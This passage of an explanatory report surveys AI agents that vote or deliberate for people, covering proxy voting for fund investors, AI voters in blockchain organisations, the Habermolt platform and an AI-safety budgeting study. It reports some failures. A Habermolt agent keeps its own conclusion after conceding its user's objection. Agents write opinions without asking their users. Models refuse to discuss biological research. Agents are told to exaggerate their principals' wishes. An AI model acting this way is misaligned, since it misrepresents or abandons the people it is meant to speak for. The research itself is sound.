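| Does it carry out those views accurately? | Fairly well for investors who choose a policy | It depends on who agrees to serve | Uncertain, and perhaps worse for some groups |
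| Are the views well informed? | Often not | Yes, for members | Perhaps, if the AI can predict informed views |
| Is it affordable for millions of people? | Yes, but few take part | Cheap for the fund, but demanding for members | Yes |
| Does it get investors involved? | Very little so far | Yes, for a few | It could encourage or replace involvement |

As in other shareholder votes, an investor's influence would depend on how much money she had in the fund. Investor i, with s_i invested, has this share of the vote:

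v_i = s_i / (total invested in the fund)

Each investor's AI representative estimates p_i, the probability that she would support a proposal. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's share and adds up the results. It can use the probabilities as they are or first round each one to yes or no. Fulay and colleagues leave both options open, but the choice can reverse the outcome.

| Investor | Share of the fund | Probability of a yes | Rounded vote |
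|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 0.4 | No |
| Ben | 30% | 0.9 | Yes |
| Chloe | 10% | 0.8 | Yes |
| Support in the fund | | 59% | 40% |

If the fund casts all its votes with the majority, it supports the proposal under the first method and opposes it under the second. It could also split its votes in proportion, which would make the difference smaller.

Which method is better depends on why the model gave Ana a 0.4. If the model has little information about her view, treating her as 40% in favour limits the damage from a wrong guess. If she is firmly opposed and the estimate is merely cautious, the fund has given 24% of its votes to a side she rejects. An error about Ana also matters six times as much as one about Chloe, so reporting only the average accuracy per investor could hide a serious problem.

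### How an investor would control her proxy

Fulay and colleagues want investors to authorise their proxies by describing their values at the start and updating that description over time. Investors would answer questions about subjects likely to come up that year and could explain their answers. For instance, an investor might support climate proposals in general but make an exception for the industry she works in. The proxy would report each vote with an explanation, and she could correct its mistakes.

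Corrections after a company's annual meeting can only improve later votes. To overrule a vote, the investor would need to see it early enough to respond. She might also want to know the proxy's confidence, since an explanation can sound convincing even when the vote is a guess. Many investors would probably ignore the reports anyway. Even users of Habermolt, a platform built around AI representatives, rarely correct their agents.

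It is harder to decide what to do about the 98% who didn't join Vanguard's pilot. If investors have to sign up for an AI representative, most may never do so, and the fund's votes will still reflect a small minority. If everyone gets one automatically, the representatives of people who supplied no information will have to rely on demographic details and the model's defaults. A fund could avoid this by leaving those people's votes with its manager, as happens now, but then the AI would do little for the investors it was supposed to include.

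Fulay and colleagues describe their representatives as delegates, but hope that better technology will let later versions predict how investors would vote if they had far more time and knowledge. That is Yudkowsky's standard, and it carries the risk found in the earlier experiment, that the model will present its own opinion as the investor's informed one. The researchers suggest showing people these predictions so that they can accept or reject them.

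### What asset managers have adopted

The systems that asset managers adopted in 2026 are much less ambitious. In January, JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using proxy advisers, the firms that tell large investors how to vote, for US companies. An internal AI platform called Proxy IQ now analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). JPMorgan was the first major asset manager to make such a move, according to Torrenzano (2026) in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*. Wells Fargo followed with its own platform, according to EIN Presswire's *A Proxy Odyssey*.

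Proxy IQ serves the portfolio manager, so it is closer to an analyst than to an AI representative. The people whose money is invested influence it only through what the manager already knows about them.

AI could still make shareholder votes less fragile. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, dominate the market for voting advice, and a mistake by either can spread to many of its clients. EIN Presswire's *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* predicts that AI will let managers write separate policies for individual funds, so funds run by the same company may vote differently. It also predicts that companies and activists will try to influence which data the systems use and how much weight they give it. Outsiders would find this lobbying harder to notice than a public campaign. *A Proxy Odyssey* adds that companies will lose one of their main clues to how investors will vote, because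 they can read a proxy adviser's reports but can't inspect a manager's private AI.

### AI voters in token-holder organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, have gone further. These groups manage software or money by letting holders of their digital tokens vote, usually with one vote per token. Turnout is low, and voting power tends to be concentrated among a few holders. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) observes that AI agents could bring in more voters or concentrate power further, and that no DAO limits the share of votes these agents can control.

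Arbitrum, which governs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, has already argued about such a limit. In September 2024 it gave the voting power of 7 million tokens to a pool run by Event Horizon, so that people with few tokens could have more influence. Event Horizon later redesigned the pool around AI. In what it calls the emperor-consul model, each person tells an agent in general terms what they want, and the agent acts as their delegate, voting for them and reporting back.

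By then the pool was Arbitrum's 19th-largest voter, according to Goverland, an app for following DAO votes. In 2025 Sinkas asked members to cut the pool's 7 million votes to 100,000 (*Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*). Many liked the experiment but objected that Arbitrum had never approved the change to AI. One organisation pointed out that barely 18 people had voted the previous December, yet the pool had 187 active agents, and asked who was controlling them.

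In the pool's own vote on the proposal, 189 of the 218 votes favoured the cut. It isn't clear how many came from people and how many from agents acting alone. Because the pool casts its tokens as a single block, a narrow majority inside it could have directed all 7 million, even if every agent were perfectly faithful. The pool was still voting on Arbitrum matters in December 2025, according to Goverland.

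Cybergov, a system on the Polkadot blockchain, does not represent any particular person. Three language models assess each proposal, and their combined judgement decides the vote. *Cybergov V0* justifies this with the logic of the jury theorem. If each model is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of the three will be right 64.8% of the time. The gain shrinks if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

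Cybergov is therefore a trustee for the whole network. It publishes its reasons, and anyone can publicly ask for another vote. Its developer, Karim, admits that it is better at judging whether a proposal looks good than whether the people behind it will deliver. It abstains when a proposal depends heavily on outside links, because someone could change the linked pages after the vote. The Web3 Foundation lent it voting power under a programme whose latest round ended in January 2026, according to Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices*.

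There is little evidence about whether such systems vote well. *DAO-AI* (2025) reports that a simulated AI voter agreed with the final result of DAO votes about 93% of the time. That is weak evidence that it would represent any individual faithfully, and in a DAO that approves nearly everything, an agent that always voted yes would do about as well. The study also found that markets responded at least as well to decisions the AI endorsed as to those that people approved. Market response is a more relevant test for a trustee, though token prices can rise for many other reasons.

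The Near Foundation, which supports another blockchain, has planned something closer to Hidalgo's digital twins. MEXC News' *Near Foundation is working on an AI 'digital twin' for governance votes* describes a gradual rollout in which AI delegates would first work like chatbots, then represent large groups, and finally represent each member. Near's members may not be eager to delegate. House of Stake, the body through which they vote, reported in 2026 that only 139 of the 425 addresses with voting power had delegated it. It paused its scheme for officially endorsed human delegates and did not include AI delegates in its plan for the rest of the year. People might feel differently about an agent that followed their own instructions, but those who care enough to register often seem to want to vote themselves.

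### Who is responsible for the vote

An American investment adviser is legally responsible for how it votes its clients' shares, whether or not it uses AI. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces this duty to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor said that pension managers must vote solely for the benefit of the plan's members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, adopted a similar principle in 2003. Advisers must also keep records of their votes (Seward & Kissel, *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities*).

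Brian Daly, who runs the SEC division that oversees advisers, welcomed AI in that speech, one day after news of JPMorgan's decision. But he said advisers must train and supervise it, and its work must be transparent, consistent and auditable, according to ESG Dive. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026) reports his view that AI that can cast votes should not replace human judgement. He was not speaking for the SEC as a whole. In later remarks, he said SEC staff were still working on the policy, according to Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies*.

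Mayer Brown's *New Proxy Advisor Developments* (2026) reports that Daly also questioned whether an adviser meets its duty if it routinely follows a proxy adviser's standard recommendations without thinking about them. The same doubt would apply to an adviser that approved whatever its AI suggested. He has said that not voting makes sense in many situations, so a manager could choose not to vote when the AI's recommendation is uncertain.

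An adviser has a trustee's duty, because the law requires advisers to act in the client's interest. This duty fits Proxy IQ better than it fits an AI delegate. Suppose an investor wants her proxy to support a climate proposal that would probably reduce her returns. A delegate should vote for it, but a fund manager who did so might have to explain why the vote was in her interest. Fulay and colleagues consider the law on such proxies uncertain, since financial rules are written for decisions made by people. They want systems to disclose their criteria so that investors can challenge a vote.

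Responsibility is even less clear in DAOs. Karim holds the keys to Cybergov's main account and is the obvious person to complain to, but Event Horizon's critics could not establish who was instructing its agents. Some organisations have created conventional legal entities to deal with outsiders, such as House of Stake's foundation. Delaware has proposed a new type of company for AI agents to run. On October 26, 2026, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked the state's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

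## Habermolt, a public platform where agents deliberate for their users

Habermolt is a public website for group discussions where every agent belongs to one user, who can read and change anything it writes. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built the site during a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town, which ended in April 2026 according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. They took the idea from the Habermas Machine, but their agents write the opinions as well as the shared statements.

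By late May 2026, the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions, about 15 per agent. The launch announcement listed discussions about AI adoption, whether employees should own their agents, and whether democracy was a mistake. Groups of friends could also use the site privately to decide where to have dinner.

### How one user's views reach the result

Suppose Nadia, who has a 13-year-old son, signs up. Her agent chats with her casually, one question at a time, and saves what it learns about her values in a memory, a plain text document she can edit. The agent uses the same memory in every discussion it joins.

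Nadia also sets a schedule, which the site calls a heartbeat. Each time it runs, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about her. It joins one about banning social media for children under 15 and writes an opinion of two to four sentences without asking her. If she had sent it to that discussion herself, it would have interviewed her about the topic first.

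The agent then reads everyone's opinions. If it judges that the proposed statements leave out an important position, it can add a statement of one to three sentences meant to express common ground. It also ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit Nadia's values. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses, then picks a winner from all the agents' rankings.

Habermolt has no rounds, so the winner can change whenever an agent joins or proposes a statement. Suppose Nadia's agent has ranked four statements in the order A, B, C, D when another agent adds E. The site puts E in the middle of her ranking (A, B, E, C, D), does the same to everyone else's, and recalculates the winner. At first, E loses head-to-head against any statement that most agents had in their top half, but it can rise as agents reconsider it on their scheduled runs.

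Once a week, Nadia gets an email asking her to check one of her agent's actions. A language model compares each action she hasn't reviewed with the agent's memory of her and picks the one most likely to misrepresent her. She can then edit the text, tell the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it. But if the agent misunderstood her in the interview, the opinion it gives will match its memory of her, so the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

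The interview may also change what the user says. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a parent in this same discussion who leans towards a ban when an agent asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against one when it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Either answer would be sincere, and the agent would store whichever one its question had encouraged.

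### Why opinions written from memory sound alike

The site can include absent people only because agents can write opinions without consulting them. Low and colleagues therefore wanted to know whether these opinions reflected individual users as accurately as opinions written after an interview on the topic. They had no direct measure of this, so they looked at how similar the opinions in each discussion were.

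Their measure was cosine similarity. A model first converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

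| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity to others in the discussion | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, by an agent hosted on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions written from memory were clearly more alike. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents in that discussion had a memory that Low and colleagues count as substantial, though their threshold was only 200 characters, about two sentences.

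A similarity score near 0.75 doesn't necessarily mean that everyone is saying the same thing. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of AI answers to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. The scores from the two studies are only roughly comparable, because different models convert text into vectors differently, and Low and colleagues don't name the one they used.

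Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of agreement. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) took a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A version with a few words changed to reverse its meaning scored 0.87 against the original, while a statement that shared the original's view but used different words scored only 0.82. Similarity does have some relation to approval. On real discussion platforms, people were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to approve of the statements closest to their own than of the most distant ones. But Blair and colleagues found that most of this difference probably came from wording that happens to go with particular views.

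Even if the opinions really did agree, the users they represent might agree too. Low and colleagues argue that differences between the users can't fully explain the gap, but their data doesn't rule out that explanation. The people who were interviewed had chosen to be, perhaps because they had unusual or detailed views on the topic. With only 33 opinions, a few such people could have a large effect. Variety wouldn't prove accuracy either, because a set of opinions would be just as varied if each one were assigned to the wrong person.

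The repeated opening is better evidence of a problem, since 36 people would be very unlikely to choose the same words. It shows that the model supplied much of the language, but not that it supplied the positions. Habermolt tells agents to say they have no clear position when a user's profile gives no clear signal. If those agents knew nothing relevant about their users, most of them should have said so. A direct test would have each agent write one version from memory and another after interviewing its user on the topic, then ask the user to judge both.

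### More models and longer memories

Users could also connect agents they ran elsewhere, which could use other models and instructions. Low and colleagues expected these agents to produce more varied opinions if the sameness came from Habermolt's own model. The outside agents' opinions were no more varied, which suggests that language models in general tend to respond alike on such topics. This evidence is only suggestive, because Low and colleagues assumed without checking that the outside agents used a wider range of models.

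Other research partly supports their explanation. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models the same open-ended prompts and found that answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this work and found that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some convergence remained, since pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. Neither study compared the models with people, who also repeat one another. About 80% of the AI metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected involved a river, which is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

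Agents with longer user profiles wrote opinions that were slightly more similar to those of other agents (correlation +0.15). The relationship is weak, and people with long profiles may simply resemble one another.

A controlled experiment had similar results. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) had seven models answer 100 questions as 20 imaginary people, and varied how much information the models received about each person. One sentence giving each person's job produced most of the gain in variety. Adding facts such as age, race and location did not consistently help, and with some models the answers became less varied. A 150-word life story helped a little. Adding more people widened the range of opinions more than describing the same people in more detail.

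Yao measured variety among invented people, so the experiment can't show whether a long profile helps an agent represent a real person. Park and colleagues found that long interviews improved predictions of people's survey answers. The two results are compatible if the value of personal information depends on how closely it relates to the question, as the studies of digital twins suggested.

### Statements that agents recognise and statements a government could use

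Participants should recognise a shared statement as their own, but it should also be specific enough to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing such a statement, using opinions from ten real discussions.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. For each agent, the judge read the user's profile and the agent's opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a baseline that a single model had written from all the opinions. It chose twice, with the two statements in swapped order, and the researchers counted only the choices that stayed the same. The judges also rated how specific each statement was, from 1 to 5. A vague call for transparent and accountable AI would score 2, while a statement requiring AI companies to publish certain documents within 30 days of a release and pass an independent audit every year could score 4.

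| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT / Claude) | Specificity (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the statement (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One model, told to find the strongest position | 42% / 71% | 1.7 / 1.1 |
| Habermolt's method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, counted another way | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
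| One model writes 15 options and the agents rank them | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Agents start from their own users' views, then rank the results | 20% / 37% | 1.8 / 1.5 |

The other three methods were variations on those in the last two rows, and neither judge preferred any of them to the baseline more than 42% of the time.

Habermolt's method produced the statements that best matched the agents' views, while the model told to be specific wrote the ones easiest to act on. Low and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, because a statement that suits every agent has to stay close to the views they already share, and one that names a deadline or an institution will put some of them off.

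This is plausible, but the evidence depends heavily on which model is the judge. GPT rated the specific statements much less representative than Habermolt's, at 26% against 62%. Claude rated them nearly as representative, at 87% against 93%, and almost twice as specific. A designer who trusted Claude's ratings would have little reason to accept a vague statement. Averaging the two judges' scores hides this disagreement, and ten discussions are too few to settle it.

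Both judges also compared the statements with the agents' written opinions, and no users took part. If an agent's opinion is mostly the model's generic view of a topic, a generic statement will match it well. A high score could therefore partly reflect the sameness found in the earlier test.

The researchers had worried that agents which both write and rank the statements would write whatever was likely to win instead of what their users believe. The methods that separated the two jobs did worse, so this doesn't seem to be a serious problem. But Habermolt had an advantage in the comparison because its agents had proposed and ranked statements over several weeks, while the alternatives had to work in one go.

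By July, Low and Duys were more critical of their own design. In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, they compared it to a popularity contest that produces bland statements nobody objects to. The ranking rule always produces a winner, even when the users fundamentally disagree, so calling the result a consensus can be misleading. They suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to make it more specific. The agents would then need to rank the new version, since an agent that ranked a call for "accountable AI" first might reject a version that adds a 30-day deadline.

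### Eight users who corrected an opinion

Users can correct almost everything on Habermolt, but few do. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one. Low and colleagues also found just one ranking per agent in each discussion, so apparently nobody had changed a ranking. The rankings decide the winner, so if a user softens her agent's opinion but leaves its ranking alone, her correction doesn't affect the count.

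Users' few corrections give some idea of what agents get wrong. Low and colleagues studied 12 cases in which users told their agents what to fix, about half of them after a special email about risky actions. Some users thought the agent had overstated their view. One changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted to add something the agent had left out, and one complained that they couldn't understand the opinion at all.

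Habermolt's instructions may have caused some of these mistakes. They forbid words such as "however" and tell the agent not to present both sides, so that it takes a clear position instead of writing a balanced summary. An agent that follows them could easily turn a qualified view into an absolute one. A test that checked only whether the agent had picked the right side would miss this error.

Fixing an opinion wasn't always easy. Users saved a new version in nine of the 12 cases, but in two of those they had to make substantial changes by hand. In one of the other three, the agent's opinion favoured world government, and the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

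### Why silence isn't consent

It would be convenient to assume that the 83 users who never revised an opinion were satisfied. But they may not have read what their agents wrote, or may not have cared enough to change it. The share of users who make a correction depends on two things:

share who correct = share who check × share of those checking who find and fix an error

Eight out of 91 is about 9%. If every user checked, few found anything worth fixing, and the agents were doing well. But if only one in ten checked, nearly 90% of those who did found something to fix, and the agents were doing terribly. Approval would be better evidence than silence, provided the user had read the text.

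When a user does make a correction, it usually updates the agent's memory and so improves its future opinions. It doesn't change the agent's earlier opinions in similar discussions, because the memory is a single block of text and the site doesn't record which part led to which opinion. A user whose agent had made the same mistake in 15 discussions would have to find and fix each one. Low and colleagues point out that this job grows as the agent does more for its user.

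They propose dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each one to the contributions it influenced. If Nadia corrected the entry about social media, the site could find every opinion based on it. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory for AI assistants that marks a withdrawn preference as withdrawn instead of deleting it. In one of its examples, this let an agent recognise three differently worded appeals to a preference that the user had given up. If the system had deleted the preference, the agent would have had no record of what to avoid.

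Low and colleagues also want the site to ask users to choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". If the agent was wrong, its earlier opinions on the subject probably never matched the user's views and need correcting. A user who has changed her mind may want to update the discussions that are still open, but the closed ones need no correction because the opinions were accurate when the agent wrote them. Without this distinction, the researchers can't tell whether a revision reflects a mistake by the agent.

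To get more people to check, they suggest asking for reviews while users are already on the site, sending reminders more often, and giving extra warnings about risky actions. These changes are sensible but untested on Habermolt, where revision is still uncommon despite the weekly email.

A stricter solution is to count nothing until the user approves it. Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, has a similar rule for the chatbot it uses to turn citizens' problems into policy proposals. *Supercooperation*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's August 2026 account of a workshop in Seoul, reports that the party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches their experience. On Habermolt, such a rule would probably exclude most opinions and many of the absent people the site is meant to include. A compromise would be to publish two results, one from all the agents and one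 from only those whose users had approved their contributions. If the results differed, the group would know that the unchecked opinions had changed the outcome.

### Whether people check human representatives any better

A few attentive voters can watch a politician for everyone else, but an AI agent may have only its owner to check it. If 1% of a politician's 70,000 constituents pay attention, 700 people are watching the same person, as are journalists and political opponents, and any of them can tell the rest, whereas if 1% of the owners of 70,000 AI agents check their own, the other 69,300 agents go unwatched. Supporters could reply that most people rarely check what their elected representatives do either, which is a fair point against expecting every user to read every opinion.

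Outsiders can't easily check an agent the way a journalist compares a politician's vote with her promises, because only Nadia knows whether her agent has described her view correctly. Habermolt could instead ask a random sample of users to review their agents and publish how many errors they find. That would reveal common faults without requiring everyone to check, although it could miss errors that affect only a few people with unusual views.

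Low stakes probably explain some of the silence. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's July account, people won't check their agents if the outcome changes nothing, and a discussion about whether democracy was a mistake doesn't change much. The site has some committed users, including Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. The petition website Change.org has since hired the team. The Foundation's two later accounts give no new figures on revision. Petitions about rents or local schools would be a better test, because the people who sign them already care about the result. Even then, engagement may be low, since only 2% of eligible Vanguard investors joined its voting pilot although they had money at stake.

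## Agents that set an AI safety budget for the people they represent

Habermolt's users mostly stayed silent, so its designers could only guess what people thought of their agents. Anthis and colleagues from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind asked 746 people directly. They also ran thousands of discussions among simulated people to find out why some agents have more influence than others.

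The team calls its representatives pluralistic agents and wants them to bring the public into AI safety policy, which specialists now tend to write among themselves. An agent could join more discussions than the person it represents has time for, and follow technical arguments without months of training. It could perhaps also see confidential information that a company would not show to the public. The experiments used simple topics and no confidential information, so they didn't test the last two advantages.

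### An interview, a discussion and a draft

The agent first interviews its principal in private. It asks how she would divide the available funding, follows up with two questions, and promises to do its best to represent her. Collecting people's views before a group meets is an old way to keep them from following whoever speaks first.

Five agents then hold a written discussion in which each sends one message per round. They use aliases, which hide cues such as gender and status. After every round, a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafts or revises the policy. In the study with real participants, discussions lasted three rounds and the third draft was final.

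An agent must attribute its principal's views to her and not invent any. It can't accept or reject a proposal on her behalf, though it may say what she would probably accept. If someone disproves the reason for her opinion, the agent may change its position, but it can't claim that she has changed her mind.

The process has no final vote. Unlike the Habermas Machine and Habermolt, which count rankings, it relies on the Policy Writer alone to decide what the group concluded. An agent's influence therefore depends on how one model interprets its messages. The Policy Writer is also instructed to move at least one priority by ten points or more in each new draft, unless the group clearly favours the current draft. This could give extra weight to the agents' most recent messages.

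### From lists of rules to budgets

The researchers first had agents write open-ended rules for AI swarms, which are groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. Language models played 368 imaginary Americans, each with an invented life story, in 1,000 discussions. A discussion could last from 5 to 20 rounds, and the Policy Writer had to end it once another round would not change the policy. The Policy Writer ended every discussion after the fifth round.

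The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in the final policy in 90% of cases, and they rated how well the policy represented them at 4.65 out of 5. But they also liked policies from discussions in which they had no agent, finding their favourite rule in 69% of those and rating them at 3.97. Much of the agreement was therefore about rules that nearly every group wrote. For instance, 916 of the 1,000 policies required swarms to get human approval for some kinds of action. Anthis and colleagues highlight a more inventive idea, giving agents that report problems the kind of protection the law gives human whistleblowers, but only 35 policies included it.

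A list of up to ten rules also lets everyone add something without having to give anything up. One response is to treat disagreement as a useful result. In *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026), agents play the groups a policy would affect, and policymakers see where the agents failed to agree and the reasons for each position. This only helps if the agents disagree, and the agents writing rules for swarms hardly disagreed.

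Anthis and colleagues instead changed the task so that agents had to make trade-offs, asking them to divide a budget of 100% among four priorities on each topic. For privacy, the priorities were requiring consent for the use of personal data, restricting government surveillance, using as little personal data as possible, and paying people for their data. The other topics were biological research, cybersecurity, deepfakes, education and the economy.

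### Measuring an agent's influence

The researchers measured how similar the group's budget was to the one each person had wanted before the discussion:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

They halved the sum of the differences because every point that one priority loses goes to another, so the sum counts each point twice. If someone prefers a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 each, the differences add up to 40, but only 20 points have moved.

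| Priority | Preferred | Final | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Limits on surveillance | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Using less data | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Payment for data | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 |

Half of 40 is 20, so the similarity is 80.

An even split would have scored 80 for this person even if nobody had listened to her, so a better test is to compare her own group's budget with those of groups she had no part in. The researchers made this comparison in a second version of the experiment, with 6,000 discussions in which all the representatives ran on Google's Gemini models. The average similarity was 75.0 for a person's own group and 68.8 for other groups on the same topic, so having an agent in the discussion raised similarity by about six points.

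Six points is roughly the difference that an equal say would make. If a group's budget were the average of its five members' preferences, belonging to the group would cut the distance between a person's preferred budget and the group's by a fifth. The average distance from other groups' budgets was 31.2 points, and four-fifths of that is 25.0, which matches the average distance the researchers found for people's own groups. So the typical agent had about the influence that one member in five should have. The problem is that influence varied a lot from one agent to another.

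### What gave some agents more influence

The main experiment covered 5,947 discussions. The researchers started 6,000 but dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. In a real collective decision, such a refusal could leave someone without a representative.

The researchers randomly varied six things about each agent. Three were style instructions: how long its messages should be (from 5 to 100 words), how cooperative it should be, and whether it should argue analytically or appeal to emotion and identity. The other three were whether the agent stated its principal's preferred percentages, when it spoke in each round, and which model it ran on. Everything except analytical style made a significant difference.

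The Gemini version produced the same pattern. The table shows its results, with the figures for message length and cooperation calculated from the average effect of each step on the scale.

| Change to the agent | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | +3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | +3.1 |
| States its principal's percentages | +2.5 |
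| Exaggerates those percentages | +2.1 |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | +1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.3 |
| More analytical arguments | No significant effect |

Each effect is small, but having an agent at all adds only six points. If the effects add up, an agent that speaks first, writes five words at a time, cooperates fully and gives no numbers would get its principal a similarity of about 69, and she would do almost as well with no agent. An agent with the opposite settings would get her about 80.

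Differences between companies' models were larger than those within the Gemini family. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence of the five models, Mistral Large had the least, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were about equal.

The researchers told some agents to exaggerate by asking for far more than their principals wanted, such as 100% for a priority when the principal wanted 60% and the draft gave it 40%. Exaggerating worked better than giving no numbers, but in the main experiment it worked worse than stating the true ones. In the Gemini version, there was no significant difference between exaggerating and stating the true numbers.

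The measure counts any movement towards a person's original budget as influence, whether or not her agent had the better argument. An agent that conceded a good point would score lower, even if the person it represents would have conceded it too. Uncooperative agents therefore score higher partly because they are judged against opinions people formed before the discussion.

### What 746 people thought of being represented

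For the study with real people, the researchers recruited Americans through an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on different topics.

In the first, called direct discussion, the participant joined the conversation herself. "Direct" is slightly misleading, because the other four members were AI agents playing imaginary people, and nobody in the study talked to another human. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and spoke for her among similar agents. In the third, an AI interviewed her, read mock interviews with four imaginary people, and wrote the budget alone.

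At the end, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, being represented 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues summarise their results as the share of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion that representation closed:

share of gap closed = (represented − single AI) / (direct − single AI)

They report 68% for satisfaction and 82% for fairness. The satisfaction figure depends heavily on which of their measures one uses. The table gives each process's lead over the single AI in standard deviations, which reflect how much people's answers varied.

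| Measure | Lead when represented | Lead when direct | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final comparison from 1 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Quick ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68% figure matches the satisfaction questionnaire, which gave the most favourable of the three satisfaction results. The figure is only 40% using the quick ratings and 53% using the rounded averages of 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1. The fairness result is stronger, because people rated being represented about as fair as taking part directly.

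These results are encouraging for a three-question interview, but they compare being represented by an agent with talking to chatbots, which is a poor substitute for a citizens' assembly. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the AI agents. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans instead, people split evenly between preferring that discussion and preferring an agent.

The researchers also asked participants for their reactions after each round, so people who had an agent could follow what it was doing, although they couldn't step in. Someone whose agent acts while she is at work, as on Habermolt, may feel differently about the result.

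### Why satisfied people may still be badly represented

Only one item on the satisfaction questionnaire concerned the budget itself. On others, participants rated whether the process was pleasant or "wonderful" and whether they would recommend it to a friend. On the fairness questionnaire, they judged whether the process had been free of bias and based on accurate information, which they had little means of checking.

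Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't say. But these answers explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion, and people who felt accurately represented still tended to prefer speaking for themselves. Their comments suggest that they missed having control, and one wrote that their agent "was steamrolled". People whose agents happened to be less cooperative viewed being represented more favourably.

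Experiments with money show how much people's satisfaction can differ from their results. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings. After a short interview with each employee, the agents made all the deals without checking back with them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in two of them it secretly gave some people a weaker model.

The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about two more deals per person than Claude Haiku 4.5. It sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. But people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who were represented by each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what the weaker model got them.

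People can also prefer an arrangement that serves them less well. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a bargaining experiment in which 243 people preferred an AI that advised them over one that bargained for them, but their groups gained most when the bargaining agents were available.

The participants' ratings can't settle whether the agents in the budget study represented them well. A stronger test would compare the final budgets with what each participant wanted after hearing the same arguments. Anthis and colleagues say their simple task makes changes in group results hard to detect.

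### When the agent is only as good as its instructions

Instructions affected influence in the simulated discussions, but the researchers wrote those instructions. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra studied what happens when ordinary people write the instructions.

Participants wrote instructions for agents to bargain over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents gained more, so everyone had the same goal and unequal results couldn't simply reflect different wishes.

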